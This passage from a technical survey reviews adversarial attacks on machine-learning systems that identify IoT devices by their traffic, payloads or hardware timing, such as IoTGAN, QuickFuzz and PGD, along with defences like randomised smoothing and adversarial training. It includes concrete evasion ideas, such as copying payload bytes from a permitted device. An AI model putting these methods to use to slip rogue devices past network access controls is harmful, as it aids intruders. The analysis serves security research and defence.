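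$$\text{gain} = \frac{1 - r_p/r_c}{1 - c_p/c_c} - 1$$

Here $r$ is the surrogate's accuracy, $c$ is the time it takes to identify a device, and the subscripts mark the current and previous subset sizes. A positive gain means that accuracy has grown proportionally more than running time. For example, if going from 20 features to 40 raises accuracy from 80 to 96 per cent and the time from 9 to 10 milliseconds, the gain is $0.167/0.100 - 1 = 0.67$, so the attacker chooses the larger subset. If 60 features raise accuracy only to 97 per cent and take 12 milliseconds, the gain is $-0.94$ and the attacker stays with 40.

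The last step is to train the network that produces the disguise, which Hou and colleagues call the manipulative model:

$$h' = G_\theta(h,\ rh)$$

$G$ takes an original feature vector $h$ and returns an altered one, $h'$. The noise term $rh$ multiplies each feature by its own factor $r_i$. These factors also act as a mask, because $r_i$ is 0 for any feature whose alteration might interfere with the device's work and a random number between 0 and 0.1 for the rest. Hou and colleagues leave packet contents alone and count request intervals, traffic volume and port numbers among the features that a device can safely change. During training, $G$ alters traffic features, the surrogate labels the result, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring that label closer to the one the attacker wants.

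If any wrong type will do, training pushes the surrogate's answer on the altered traffic as far as possible from its answer on the original. Hou and colleagues call this misidentification:

$$\max_\theta\ L\left(\hat{M}(\mathcal{H}),\ \hat{M}(G_\theta(h,rh))\right)$$

For identity spoofing, the attacker picks a type $s$, and training brings the answer as close to it as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ L\left(s,\ \hat{M}(G_\theta(h,rh))\right)$$

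The two objectives match the untargeted and targeted forms of FGSM, except that $G$ learns a general rule instead of solving for each input separately. Once trained, $G$ can alter a new vector in a single pass without querying the target.

The mask removes the noise from protected features, but $G$ also receives the original vector, and the formula doesn't force it to return those features unchanged or to keep the others within 10 per cent. Port numbers are also a doubtful choice of feature to alter. Encrypted web services use remote port 443. If a classifier stores the port as a plain number, a 5 per cent increase gives 465, which is used for email, and the camera's server would not respond on that port.

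### Results on recorded traffic

Hou and colleagues tested IoTGAN on traces that the University of New South Wales (UNSW) recorded from 28 devices. The devices fall into four main types: cameras, hubs such as the Amazon Echo, switches and healthcare devices. They used 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing, and attacked five kinds of classifier. The table shows the share of test inputs that each classifier identified correctly in the misidentification attack.

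| Classifier | Target, no attack | Surrogate, no attack | Target under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.32% | 97.10% | 0.13% |
| Decision tree | 93.25% | 90.89% | 0.06% |
| Support vector machine | 96.58% | 95.52% | 0.08% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.33% | 91.56% | 0.23% |
| Neural network | 98.86% | 97.92% | 0.06% |

The attack made these classifiers wrong almost every time. They did worse than random guessing among 28 devices, which would be right 3.6 per cent of the time.

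However, Hou and colleagues gave the attacker an unusual advantage by training each surrogate on the same data as its target. An eavesdropper would have to use whatever traffic came within range. The surrogates were imperfect copies. The random forest was wrong on 2.7 per cent of the test inputs and its surrogate on 2.9 per cent, so the two could have disagreed on as many as 5.6 per cent, but the disguise failed on only 0.13 per cent.

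Large changes to the features would explain such complete transfer, because no classifier will label a vector as a camera if it lies far from every genuine camera. Hou and colleagues don't report how far the altered features were from the originals.

### Why cameras and switches are hard to confuse

Spoofing a chosen type worked less often. The rates below are averages of the results Hou and colleagues give for each of the five classifiers.

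| Real type | Posing as camera | Posing as hub | Posing as switch | Posing as healthcare device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | – | 92% | 70% | 90% |
| Hub | 92% | – | 72% | 92% |
| Switch | 72% | 91% | – | 92% |
| Healthcare device | 88% | 91% | 92% | – |

Most pairs are close to 90 per cent. The exceptions are a camera or a hub disguised as a switch, and a switch disguised as a camera. Hou and colleagues suggest bandwidth is the reason. A camera streams live video while a switch sends little, and the camera can't hide that difference and still work as a camera.

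The office camera from the earlier example sends 1.35 million bytes a minute. If a switch sends 100 packets of 90 bytes, or 9,000 bytes, in a minute, a camera limited to that volume would need two and a half hours to deliver one minute of video. Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Detection of Unauthorized IoT Devices Using Machine Learning Techniques* that a rogue device posing as something quiet, such as a thermostat, would have to slow down or severely compress its data. A spy might accept that, since 9,000 bytes a minute is enough for one small still picture.

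Bandwidth could also explain the results for hubs, because a switch can imitate a hub by adding traffic, but a hub has to remove traffic to imitate a switch. Wu and colleagues account for this asymmetry in NetGuise, their method for disguising one application as another, by searching the target class for example traffic that the sender can imitate without shrinking packets.

Other entries in the table are harder to explain this way. A switch disguised as a camera only has to add traffic, yet the disguise works just 72 per cent of the time. A camera passes for a healthcare device in 90 per cent of cases, even though devices such as bathroom scales and blood pressure meters send very little traffic.

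The switches are not all quiet either, because the group includes a Belkin motion detector. In *IoT Device Identification Based on Network Communication Analysis Using Deep Learning*, Kotak and Elovici (2023) counted 38,518 TCP sessions from Belkin's motion sensor and 9,029 from a Samsung camera in part of the same UNSW traces. Frequent short connections may set the switches apart as much as low volume does.

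### Altered features without altered packets

The IoTGAN results on the 28 devices come from altered features of recorded traffic, although Hou and colleagues call the system practical. They do not describe turning an altered vector back into packets, sending those packets from a device or checking that the device still worked. Their only safeguard, the mask, treats each feature separately, so it can't keep a total consistent with a count and a mean.

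Timing is another obstacle, because $G$ takes as input the feature vector of a whole minute of traffic, which can't be computed until the device has already sent those packets. A real device would have to alter each minute's traffic based on the minute before, which is easier for a plug than for a camera whose data rate jumps whenever somebody walks past.

Another difficulty, raised by Meidan and colleagues, is that a rogue device imitating a permitted model must send similar requests to that manufacturer's servers and, more importantly, get similar responses. Many classifiers use features of both incoming and outgoing traffic, and a server that rejects the impostor's login will not respond as it would to a genuine device. Meidan and colleagues judged the effort "not trivial" but did not test an attack.

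### Device Profiling and what it leaves open

As a defence, Hou and colleagues propose identifying devices by radio traits that stay the same when traffic is altered. Their system, Device Profiling, measures a signal's attenuation, phase shift, frequency offset and angle of arrival. Some of these measurements reflect flaws in the transmitter, and others the device's location. A neural network and a decision tree then match the measurements to a known device.

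The test used a Wi-Fi receiver with several antennas and a new set of devices, including a Eufy camera, a Eufy lock and an Ecobee thermostat. Device Profiling identified about 98 per cent correctly without an attack. Under attack by IoTGAN, the rate hardly changed for the first 30 rounds of the attacker's training and then stayed at about 95 per cent.

The defence's success is unsurprising, because IoTGAN changes intervals and volumes, and Device Profiling uses neither. That makes even the loss of three percentage points unexpected, and the paper doesn't explain it. Hou and colleagues argue that common users can't forge the hardware traits, but they did not test against an attacker who tries to alter the radio signal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since studied such attacks on radio classifiers, using FGSM and PGD among other methods.

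The defence also changes the task from identifying a device's type to recognising a particular device. Flaws in a transmitter are specific to one unit, so Device Profiling recognises devices it has measured before. When an employee plugs in a new camera, its radio traits don't show that it is a camera. Moving a known device to another room changes the angle and the signal's path, which could cause the defence to mistake it for an impostor. An internet provider, or a gateway that monitors only wired traffic, has no radio signal to measure.

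### A classifier that reads payloads

IoTGAN does not change the contents of packets, which are all that Kotak and Elovici's classifier uses. The classifier splits a recording into TCP sessions, removes the packet headers and keeps the first 784 bytes of what remains, adding zeros if there are fewer. Each byte, a number from 0 to 255, becomes the brightness of one pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which a small neural network then classifies.

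Identifying devices from their packet payloads can work even when the devices encrypt their data. An encrypted session normally opens with a partly readable handshake, in which the device lists the encryption methods it supports, and devices with different software send different handshakes. The method also doesn't require experts to choose features, and it works behind a home router that replaces the addresses in packet headers, because the router leaves the payload unchanged.

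The classifier was right 99.86 per cent of the time on nine IoT devices from the UNSW traces and a tenth class for laptops, phones and other ordinary equipment. Kotak and Elovici also tested it on unknown devices by leaving one device at a time out of the training data and having the classifier reject any session whose highest score fell below a threshold. Accuracy ranged from 97.9 to 99.8 per cent, with thresholds between 0.76 and 0.99. To get past this version, a rogue device would need a high score for a permitted device, and a wrong label alone would not be enough.

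### Finding the bytes that matter

Converting payloads to images makes device identification an image classification problem, but changing one byte in a handshake can end the connection. Kotak and Elovici therefore developed a way to craft adversarial examples in real time using heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a neural network's output.

They used two methods from computer vision, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM++. Both are meant for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter $k$ produces a map $A_k$ of the places where its pattern occurs. CAM adds up the maps, weighting each by its importance $w_k^c$ for a class $c$:

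$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(i,j)$$

A high value of $H_c$ at position $(i,j)$ means that the bytes around it count strongly towards device $c$. Grad-CAM++ calculates the weights from gradients, so it can handle networks with a wider range of structures. Computing either heatmap takes about one forward pass, or one forward and one backward pass, which is much faster than a search that needs thousands of queries. However, the attacker needs access to a network's internals, either those of the target or those of a surrogate.

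Kotak and Elovici tested the attack on six variants of a payload-based classifier in what they describe as a real-time, end-to-end scenario. The adversarial examples fooled the classifiers in many cases, with success rates of up to 100 per cent. This scenario is closer to practice than altering features, as IoTGAN does. But 100 per cent is the best result, and an average over all devices and variants would better indicate what an attacker can expect.

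The attacker's freedom to alter traffic depends on who receives it. If the device sends data to its manufacturer's server, it can change only the bytes that the server doesn't check. In TLS, the usual encryption protocol, the first message contains 32 bytes that the sender chooses at random, and the server accepts any value for them. These bytes make up 4 per cent of the classifier's input image, and a well-trained classifier should give them little weight because they differ in every session.

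A rogue device that reports to its owner's server has no such limit. It could open each session with 784 bytes copied from a permitted device's traffic, then send any other data. The classifier would examine only the copied bytes, and the server would discard them. This method needs no heatmap or machine learning, and it adds less than 0.1 per cent to the data the office camera sends in a minute. So although the camera could not pass for a switch by its traffic volume, it could do so by its payload, unless the gateway also checked which server it was contacting.

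### Tests of disguised traffic in 2026

No one appears to have published an attempt in 2025 or 2026 to repeat either attack on live devices. The closest recent test is in *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of household privacy. Its system pads, splits or briefly delays packets, or adds dummy traffic. It chooses an action for each ten-second window using only earlier windows, which avoids the timing problem that IoTGAN leaves unsolved.

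They tested it on three collections of IoT traffic, including one from UNSW, and measured Macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that averages how well the classifier recognises each device. The score fell by 13 to 23 per cent with limits of 10 per cent extra bandwidth and 25 milliseconds of delay, and by 28 to 44 per cent when those limits were doubled. Under the larger limits, a classifier that started at 0.95 would drop to between 0.54 and 0.68, well above the near-zero rates that Hou and colleagues report.

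The two results are not directly comparable. The camouflage system keeps to a strict budget and picks from 17 ready-made changes, while IoTGAN trains a network against a copy of the target and has no stated limit on the final change. An attacker with more bandwidth might do better than the camouflage system did. Still, the gap between the results is a reason to doubt that a device could carry out IoTGAN's alterations in full.

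Hou and colleagues also did not retrain their five traffic classifiers on disguised traffic. When Worae and colleagues trained classifiers on camouflaged traffic, the classifiers recovered much of their lost performance on two of the three datasets, including the one from UNSW, but a substantial gap remained on the third. A network operator could do the same by disguising its own devices' traffic and training its classifiers on the result.

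An attacker can also retrain in response. When Wu and colleagues let both sides retrain for four rounds, traffic disguised by NetGuise still passed as the chosen application 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for the best rival method. The NetGuise figure comes from their easier setting, in which the method has access to all the opening packets in advance.

Resistance to disguise also depends on the features a classifier uses. Classifiers that also used ports, protocols and details of the servers a device contacts remained effective against the camouflage of Worae and colleagues, which changes only the sizes, timing and number of packets. *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies* (2026) found that changes to the overall structure of the traffic reduced accuracy most, and that summarising whole windows of packets made its classifier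 less sensitive to local distortions. The changes were not designed to mislead a particular classifier, but the result suggests that an attacker who alters only a few packets will achieve little against such a system.

A device's type is easier to disguise when it is identified from text the device itself sends. Many devices answer a connection with a banner, a short text that may name the manufacturer and product, and scanning services use banners to catalogue devices across the internet. In *Obfuscating IoT Device Scanning Activity via Adversarial Example Generation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) misled scanning tools at least 80 per cent of the time by slightly changing these banners. A device can send an altered banner without changing its volume of traffic.

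Some newer classifiers identify a device within seconds of its joining the network. *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) reports up to 99 per cent accuracy on 37 devices from the first few seconds of traffic, without reading payloads. Early decisions let a gateway restrict a suspicious device before it does much harm, but they also shorten how long an impostor has to maintain its disguise. A camera could behave like a switch for ten seconds and then start streaming. Wu and colleagues found that observing more packets substantially reduced evasion. A gateway that repeated the check an hour later could base its decision on the camera's video traffic.

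## Impersonating an individual device through its timing

To impersonate an individual device on a network that identifies devices by their timing, an attacker has to reproduce the irregularities of that device's clock or processor. Imitating an approved type of device is not enough. Researchers have made very different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

### How manufacturing differences affect timing

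Small differences between devices' crystals make their clocks run slightly fast or slow, an error known as clock skew. If two identical sensors each send a packet every 10 seconds by their own clocks, and one crystal runs 20 parts per million fast, that sensor's packets leave every 9.9998 seconds. Ordinary network delays can hide a difference of 0.2 milliseconds, but over an hour the lead grows to 72 milliseconds, which a gateway can measure.

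*GTID* (Radhakrishnan, Uluagac and Beyah, 2015) identifies wireless devices from the gaps between their packets. The gaps depend on clock skew, which varies between units, and on components such as the processor, which vary between models. The GTID system summarises the gaps in a histogram and gives it to two neural networks, one of which identifies the unit and the other its type.

To load the right driver for a newly connected USB device, a computer's operating system asks the device to identify itself. USENIX's *How USB Does (and Doesn't) Work* (2014) calls this exchange bus enumeration. *Leveraging USB to Establish Host Identity Using Commodity Devices* (Bates, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) uses the timing of the exchange to identify the computer. An Android phone plugged into the computer records how long the steps take, and a classifier uses those times to distinguish machines with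 identical specifications.

The timing of processor tasks is harder to use, because a processor can't detect an error in its own clock using only that clock. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2021), the study of 25 Raspberry Pi boards mentioned earlier, therefore compares two components. The main processor sleeps for 120 seconds while a program counts the graphics processor's cycles. At 500 megahertz the count should be 60 billion, and a discrepancy of ten parts per million would change it by 600,000. The two processors share one crystal, but each has a separate circuit that multiplies the crystal's frequency.

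These differences lie within the manufacturer's tolerances, so two boards can be nearly the same by chance. The classifier recognised most boards reliably, but it labelled only 55 per cent of the worst board's measurements correctly. That board's typical cycle count was almost identical to another's, and a larger network would contain more such pairs. The method is also slow, taking more than 13 hours to collect one fingerprint of 400 measurements, each with a two-minute sleep.

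### An attacker who learns only "yes" or "no"

*Brittle Features of Device Authentication* (Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues, 2021) attacks systems that use a device's fingerprint like a password. Each device first registers a name and a signature, the feature vector computed from its timing. When the device later requests access, the server measures its timing again, and a classifier checks the new signature against the name. The server returns only "yes" or "no".

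The attacker owns one registered device and knows how the server computes signatures, but doesn't know the classifier or its scores and never sees the victim's signature. IoTGAN, by Hou and colleagues, assumes an attacker with much more information, who can train a surrogate on the administrator's labels.

For packet timing, the assumption may be too strict, because anyone within radio range can record when the victim's packets arrive. *Replicating the Signature* (2026), which studies radio fingerprints, gives the attacker such recordings and uses them to estimate the victim's hardware flaws. The timing of a USB exchange is harder to measure, because this normally requires plugging something into the victim's computer.

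An attacker who doesn't have the victim's signature starts from the signature of their own registered device and alters it until the server stops accepting it under that device's name. The altered signature has then left the region that the classifier assigns to the attacker's device, and it may have entered another device's region. The attacker submits it under other devices' names until the server accepts it under one of them.

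Garcia and colleagues' random-search attack, QuickFuzz, borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it random inputs. It picks a small random subset of the signature's features and adds a random amount to each:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim U\left(a,\ f(\upsilon)\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the original value of feature $i$, and $U$ means that every amount between $a$ and $f(\upsilon)$ is equally likely. For GTID, $a$ is 0 and $f(\upsilon)$ is $2(\upsilon+1)$. As long as the server returns "yes" for the attacker's own name, $\upsilon$ increases by one at each attempt, so the changes become larger. Large changes find the edge of the region in fewer attempts but may jump over a neighbouring device's region.

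### Estimating a gradient from yes and no

The second attack is HopSkipJumpAttack, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It estimates the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. First it finds a point on the boundary between "yes" and "no", by repeatedly halving the distance between a signature that the server accepts and one that it rejects. From this boundary point $s$ it tries $B$ small steps of size $r$ in random directions $u_b$ and computes

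$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(s + r u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the server returns "no" and $-1$ if it returns "yes". Directions that lead to "no" count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

For instance, the office camera's classifier from the FGSM example computed the score $4x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.5$ and output "camera" whenever the score was above zero. At a point on the boundary, raising $x_1$ or lowering $x_2$ keeps the output "camera", while lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$ changes it. If each change counts as a "no", these four trials give $\hat{g} = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$, which is within about 8 degrees of the true direction, $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$.

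The estimate takes more queries when there are more features. Trying each of GTID's 300 features in both directions would take 600 queries for a single step. Trying random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

### How often the server accepted an impostor

Garcia and colleagues rebuilt three published systems and ran both attacks against them. They used nine computers of the same make and model for the USB method of Bates and colleagues, and just over a dozen phones, tablets and similar devices for GTID. The third system, WDTF, identifies types of wireless device from the probe requests they send when searching for Wi-Fi networks, and here it had only four devices to distinguish.

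Every device took a turn as the attacker against every other. With $n$ devices and $r$ successful impersonations, the rate of wrongful acceptance is

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{n^2 - n}$$

The table gives averages over three runs. In the random signatures column, the attacker submitted random values from the range of its own signatures, without any search.

| System | Devices | Random signatures | QuickFuzz, 100 queries | QuickFuzz, 500 queries | Gradient estimate, 100 queries | Gradient estimate, 500 queries |
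|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 9 | 0% | 10% | 24% | 3% | 40% |
| GTID | just over 12 | 7% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| WDTF | 4 | 25% | 11% | 17% | 25% | 67% |

At a rate of 24 per cent, each of the nine computers could impersonate about two of the other eight on average, and one would often be enough. In a separate test, each attacker stopped at its first success, so the highest possible rate was nine successes among 72 pairs, or 12.5 per cent. QuickFuzz reached 10 per cent with an average of 74 queries, which means that about seven of the nine attackers succeeded.

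The earlier paper *A Passive Technique for Fingerprinting Wireless Devices* (Uluagac, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) described GTID as resilient under various attacker models. Those models evidently did not include an attacker who adapts to the server's answers.

The gradient estimate did well against the USB system, whose signatures have 29 features, and badly against GTID, plausibly because 500 queries provide little information about GTID's 300 dimensions. The WDTF results need more caution. Four devices form only 12 pairs, so a single pair changes the rate by more than 8 percentage points. WDTF also accepted random signatures in 25 per cent of pairs after about eight queries, a higher rate than QuickFuzz achieved with 500. Results against such a weak system are little evidence of how sophisticated an attack has to be.

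The query counts exclude the queries used for tuning. Garcia and colleagues used 5 to 20 queries to find suitable step sizes for QuickFuzz, but between 500 and 3,000 to tune the gradient attack. With tuning included, the 40 and 67 per cent rates took between 1,000 and 3,500 queries. An attacker can spread the tuning over many sessions, as the paper says of QuickFuzz, but a server that logs failed attempts could still detect them.

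A server could also lock a device out after several failures, which would rarely affect honest users. The rebuilt GTID recognised genuine devices 83 per cent of the time, so if failures are independent, a genuine device would fail five times in a row about once in 7,000 tries. With a limit of five failures per name, an attacker could still make four attempts under each of a dozen names, 48 in all, without being locked out. Counting failures by the device that makes them would work better, provided that the server can tell which device that is.

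### A handful of brittle features

To find out why the attacks worked, Garcia and colleagues used LIME, a method that approximates a classifier near one input with a simple weighted sum. The weights show which features contributed most to the decision. Matching the victim on five or fewer features was enough for a signature to succeed. For example, an attacker could impersonate the computer named "vatta" by matching four of its 29 features.

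The five-feature finding comes from LIME's approximation, and Garcia and colleagues did not test whether the attack still succeeded when only those features were altered. But the finding is consistent with QuickFuzz's success, because a search that changes a few random features at a time would seldom work if a match required changing dozens.

Removing the weak features would not solve the problem, because they differed between victims and between the two attacks. Garcia and colleagues also found that a feature's information gain, a standard measure of how much it helps to separate classes, did not predict whether an attacker could exploit it, so a designer could not make the classifier safe by keeping only the features with the highest gain.

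### Randomised smoothing

Garcia and colleagues then tried a defence that doesn't depend on choosing features. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier, $c$ a possible label and $\eta$ random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. The classifier also trains on noisy data so that it can handle the noisy copies. If an attack relies on a narrow region of the feature space that the classifier mislabels, it fails because most of the noisy copies fall outside that region.

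The method comes with a guarantee. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. An attacker's signature that starts out correctly labelled stays that way within this distance. QuickFuzz may go well beyond it, because its changes to GTID signatures were on average two and a half times as long as the signatures themselves.

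Garcia and colleagues applied smoothing to GTID with $\sigma = 0.5$. Wrongful acceptance fell to 1 per cent under QuickFuzz and to zero under the gradient attack. The 1 per cent should be compared with 7 per cent, not 24, because they tested the defence only against attackers who stopped at their first success. The number of attackers accepted as at least one other device fell from nearly all to one or two.

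Smoothing also made the system reject some genuine devices. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity to learn from noisy data and suggest a more expressive model. They had also replaced GTID's rules for accepting a device, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the new rules. They did not apply the defence to the USB system, which uses a random forest, or to WDTF, which uses a statistical distance.

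### Forty-five Raspberry Pis and a white-box attacker

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, whose attack on hardware timing first appeared in 2022 and then in a journal in 2024, give the attacker full access to the classifier, unlike Garcia and colleagues.

The data came from 45 Raspberry Pis, ten each of three models and fifteen of a fourth, which ran identical software for 100 days. The software counted graphics processor cycles during sleeps and other tasks, and timed memory operations, 100 storage reads and 100 storage writes. Each measurement contained 215 values. The classifier examined ten successive measurements at a time. It combined a convolutional network with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

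The system's average F1 score was 0.96. This score combines the share of a board's samples that the system labels correctly with the share of samples given that board's label that came from it. Even for the board it recognised least well, the system labelled 80 per cent of samples correctly. It accepts a board if it labels at least half of the board's samples correctly, so every board passed.

The four models run at different speeds and are easy to tell apart, as the group noted in its 2021 study. Picking one board out of 10 or 15 is harder, and the score doesn't show how well the method would work with thousands.

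### Heating the board

An attacker might disrupt identification by heating or cooling the device, without altering any data. During data collection, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues added heatsinks and switched fans on and off, so the boards' temperatures ranged from 30 °C to more than 60 °C. To simulate an attack, they sorted each board's samples by temperature, trained a new classifier on the coolest 80 per cent and tested it on the hottest 20 per cent. They then did the reverse.

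Average F1 was 0.96 on the hottest samples and 0.94 on the coolest. Two boards were more sensitive to temperature, and their recognition fell to about 65 per cent of samples. They would still pass at the 50 per cent threshold, but the network would reject them if an administrator had set it at 70 per cent.

The weak effect of temperature makes sense because the main and graphics processors share a chip and a crystal, so heat probably slows or speeds both together. But nobody deliberately heated a board, and the test doesn't cover temperatures outside the recorded range. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could use heat to make one board resemble another.

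Restarting a device may disrupt identification more than heating it does. In the group's 2021 tests, two alternative methods recognised boards only until they rebooted, because the operating system then distributed its work differently among the processor's cores. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by fixing the clock speeds and giving the measurements a reserved core and the highest priority. Malware with administrator rights could presumably undo those settings, which would disrupt identification even if it didn't allow impersonation.

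### How well the white-box attacks worked

For the impersonation test, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues chose one target board of each model and altered the samples from the other boards of that model to match it. Besides FGSM, BIM, PGD and JSMA, they tried the momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds a running average of earlier gradients to BIM to make the search less likely to get stuck. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attacks look for the smallest change that works, and NewtonFool gradually lowers the score of the correct label. Boundary Attack starts from an input the classifier already mislabels and moves it closer to the original, using only the classifier's final decisions.

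| Attack | Limit ε | Success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 31% | 9 seconds |
| BIM | 0.5 | 88% | 13 minutes |
| MIM | 0.05 | 85% | 13 minutes |
| PGD | 0.6 | 88% | 12 minutes |
| NewtonFool | – | 10% | 19 minutes |
| C&W, limiting the overall change | – | 18% | 18 hours |
| C&W, limiting the largest change | – | 8% | 39 hours |
| Boundary Attack | – | 25% | 4.4 days |

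JSMA failed altogether. The paper doesn't give the number of samples behind each time, so the times show only how the attacks compare.

According to the text, FGSM, BIM and MIM all succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, but the table gives 31 per cent for FGSM. The table is probably right, because the same figure appears in the comparison of defences. "FGSM" in the text may be a slip for PGD, which exceeded 85 per cent. A success rate of 31 per cent would normally leave the impostor below the acceptance threshold, while the rates for BIM, MIM and PGD would put it well above.

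The lowest success rates are no better than chance. An attack that made the classifier pick another board of the same model at random would hit the target one time in 9 for three of the models and one time in 14 for the fourth, or about 10 per cent of the time overall. NewtonFool scored 10 per cent, and Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues say that it caused misidentification without reaching the chosen target.

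They consider the size of the changes irrelevant, but it affects whether a board could produce the altered values. If the scaled features run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets each one move by half its range. MIM is therefore more worrying than PGD, because it succeeded almost as often with a limit one-twelfth the size.

### Adversarial training and distillation

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested two defences, adversarial training and distillation, separately and together. For adversarial training, they made untargeted examples with FGSM, BIM and PGD, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Distillation trains a second classifier on the scores of the first, so a sample from board 7 might have the label "70 per cent board 7, 20 per cent board 12" instead of "board 7". Training on these scores tends to make the second classifier's own scores change less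 abruptly as the input changes, which leaves an attacker with smaller gradients to follow.

| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| BIM | 88% | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| MIM | 85% | 80% | 19% | 18% |
| PGD | 88% | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| Boundary Attack | 25% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

With both defences, the highest attack success rate was 18 per cent, and ordinary accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. Distillation alone barely affected MIM, so it seems to have hindered particular search methods more than it removed the weakness. According to the text, the combination had the lowest success rate in seven of eight attacks, but the published table shows this for only four. Training the combined model was also unstable and took several attempts, so an operator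 might reasonably use adversarial training alone.

Other measurements in the paper give less reason for confidence. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change that would alter the classifier's output. For untargeted changes, it fell slightly with both defences, from 0.0056 to 0.0052. Loss sensitivity rose from 5.1 to 6.8, which the paper lists as an improvement even though it says lower values are better. Both measures should have improved clearly if the defended classifier were much harder to mislead.

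The attacks on the defended models also used the limits chosen to work best on the undefended model. An attacker would retune these limits for the defended models, and might try attack methods that the training data did not include. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues warn that attacks based on generative networks could still succeed often.

The attacks may also still make the defended classifier wrong quite often, even though it identifies the altered samples as the target device only 12 to 18 per cent of the time. Unaltered samples would be identified as the target less than 1 per cent of the time, and random misidentification would produce the target about 10 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier was wrong under attack, the figure that would matter to an administrator whose own devices an attacker wanted to lock out.

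The acceptance threshold of one half does not give full protection either, because a white-box attacker can test each altered sample on a copy of the classifier and send only those that work. If 18 per cent of samples work, the attacker must prepare about five or six for each one sent.

### Getting the altered measurements in

All of these attacks change the measured timings afterwards, and none of the devices ran at the altered timing. Feng and Sehatbakhsh find this common in their review and judge existing attacks on fingerprints "largely unrealistic" because most are simulations that need a lot of access to the classifier.

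In the systems that Garcia and colleagues attacked, the server or a phone measures the device from outside, so an attacker has to change the timing itself. Against GTID, the attacker does this by delaying packets. Delaying one packet lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, so two entries in the histogram change together. QuickFuzz changes entries independently and can only raise those of GTID, but in a histogram of a fixed number of gaps, raising one entry must lower another. The GTID data also came from a tool that sends data as fast as the connection allows. At 20 megabits a second, full-sized packets are only about 0.6 milliseconds apart, and other Wi-Fi traffic would disturb any gaps the attacker had arranged.

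This measurement noise could wipe out the gradient attack's changes to USB signatures, which averaged 8 per cent of the signatures' length. QuickFuzz's changes averaged 169 per cent, so they would survive more noise but might require delays that no real computer shows. An attacker who controls the computer's operating system could slow down some steps of the USB exchange but could not speed up the hardware. Probe requests are probably the easiest to imitate, because a device's software largely controls their timing.

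A Raspberry Pi measures itself and sends the results to a server, so an attacker who controls the software could change the numbers. The 2021 method assumes that the legitimate administrator keeps control of even a malicious board. The recommended safeguard is to take the measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software can't tamper with, but only a simulated version was available on the Raspberry Pi. Cryptographic signatures could protect the results on their way to the server, but they add overhead that fingerprinting was partly meant to avoid.

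The later study assumes that encryption and high privileges prevent an attacker from stealing a fingerprint and sending it from another device. But its own attack requires altering the measurements before they reach the classifier, which the same protections should also prevent. If those protections fail, the attacker may not need PGD, because a recording of the victim's measurements would be enough, perhaps with a little noise added so that no two submissions are identical. PGD is useful only to an attacker who can alter the measurements and knows the classifier but has no recording of the victim.

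An attacker could still use a recording if the server changed the task each time, for instance by asking for a sleep of 60 seconds instead of 120, because clock skew is a ratio. If the victim's graphics processor counts 60,000,600,000 cycles in 120 seconds, an attacker who has recorded that figure can expect it to count about 30,000,300,000 in 60.

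## Attack traffic that passes for a device's normal behaviour

An attacker who misuses an approved device does not need to forge an identity, but must keep the device's traffic within the limits that the network's classifier has learned for it.

### How a narrow routine exposes an attack

These limits are tight for many IoT devices. For *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) recorded traffic from nine household devices over several months. In their training data, an Amazon Echo speaker never sent more than four DNS packets (used to look up internet addresses) in any one minute, whereas a laptop has no such limit.

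An operator can train a classifier for IoT devices on normal traffic alone. Such a classifier can flag new attacks that one trained on known attacks may miss. Some networks also enforce Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) profiles, which list the network activity a device is supposed to need.

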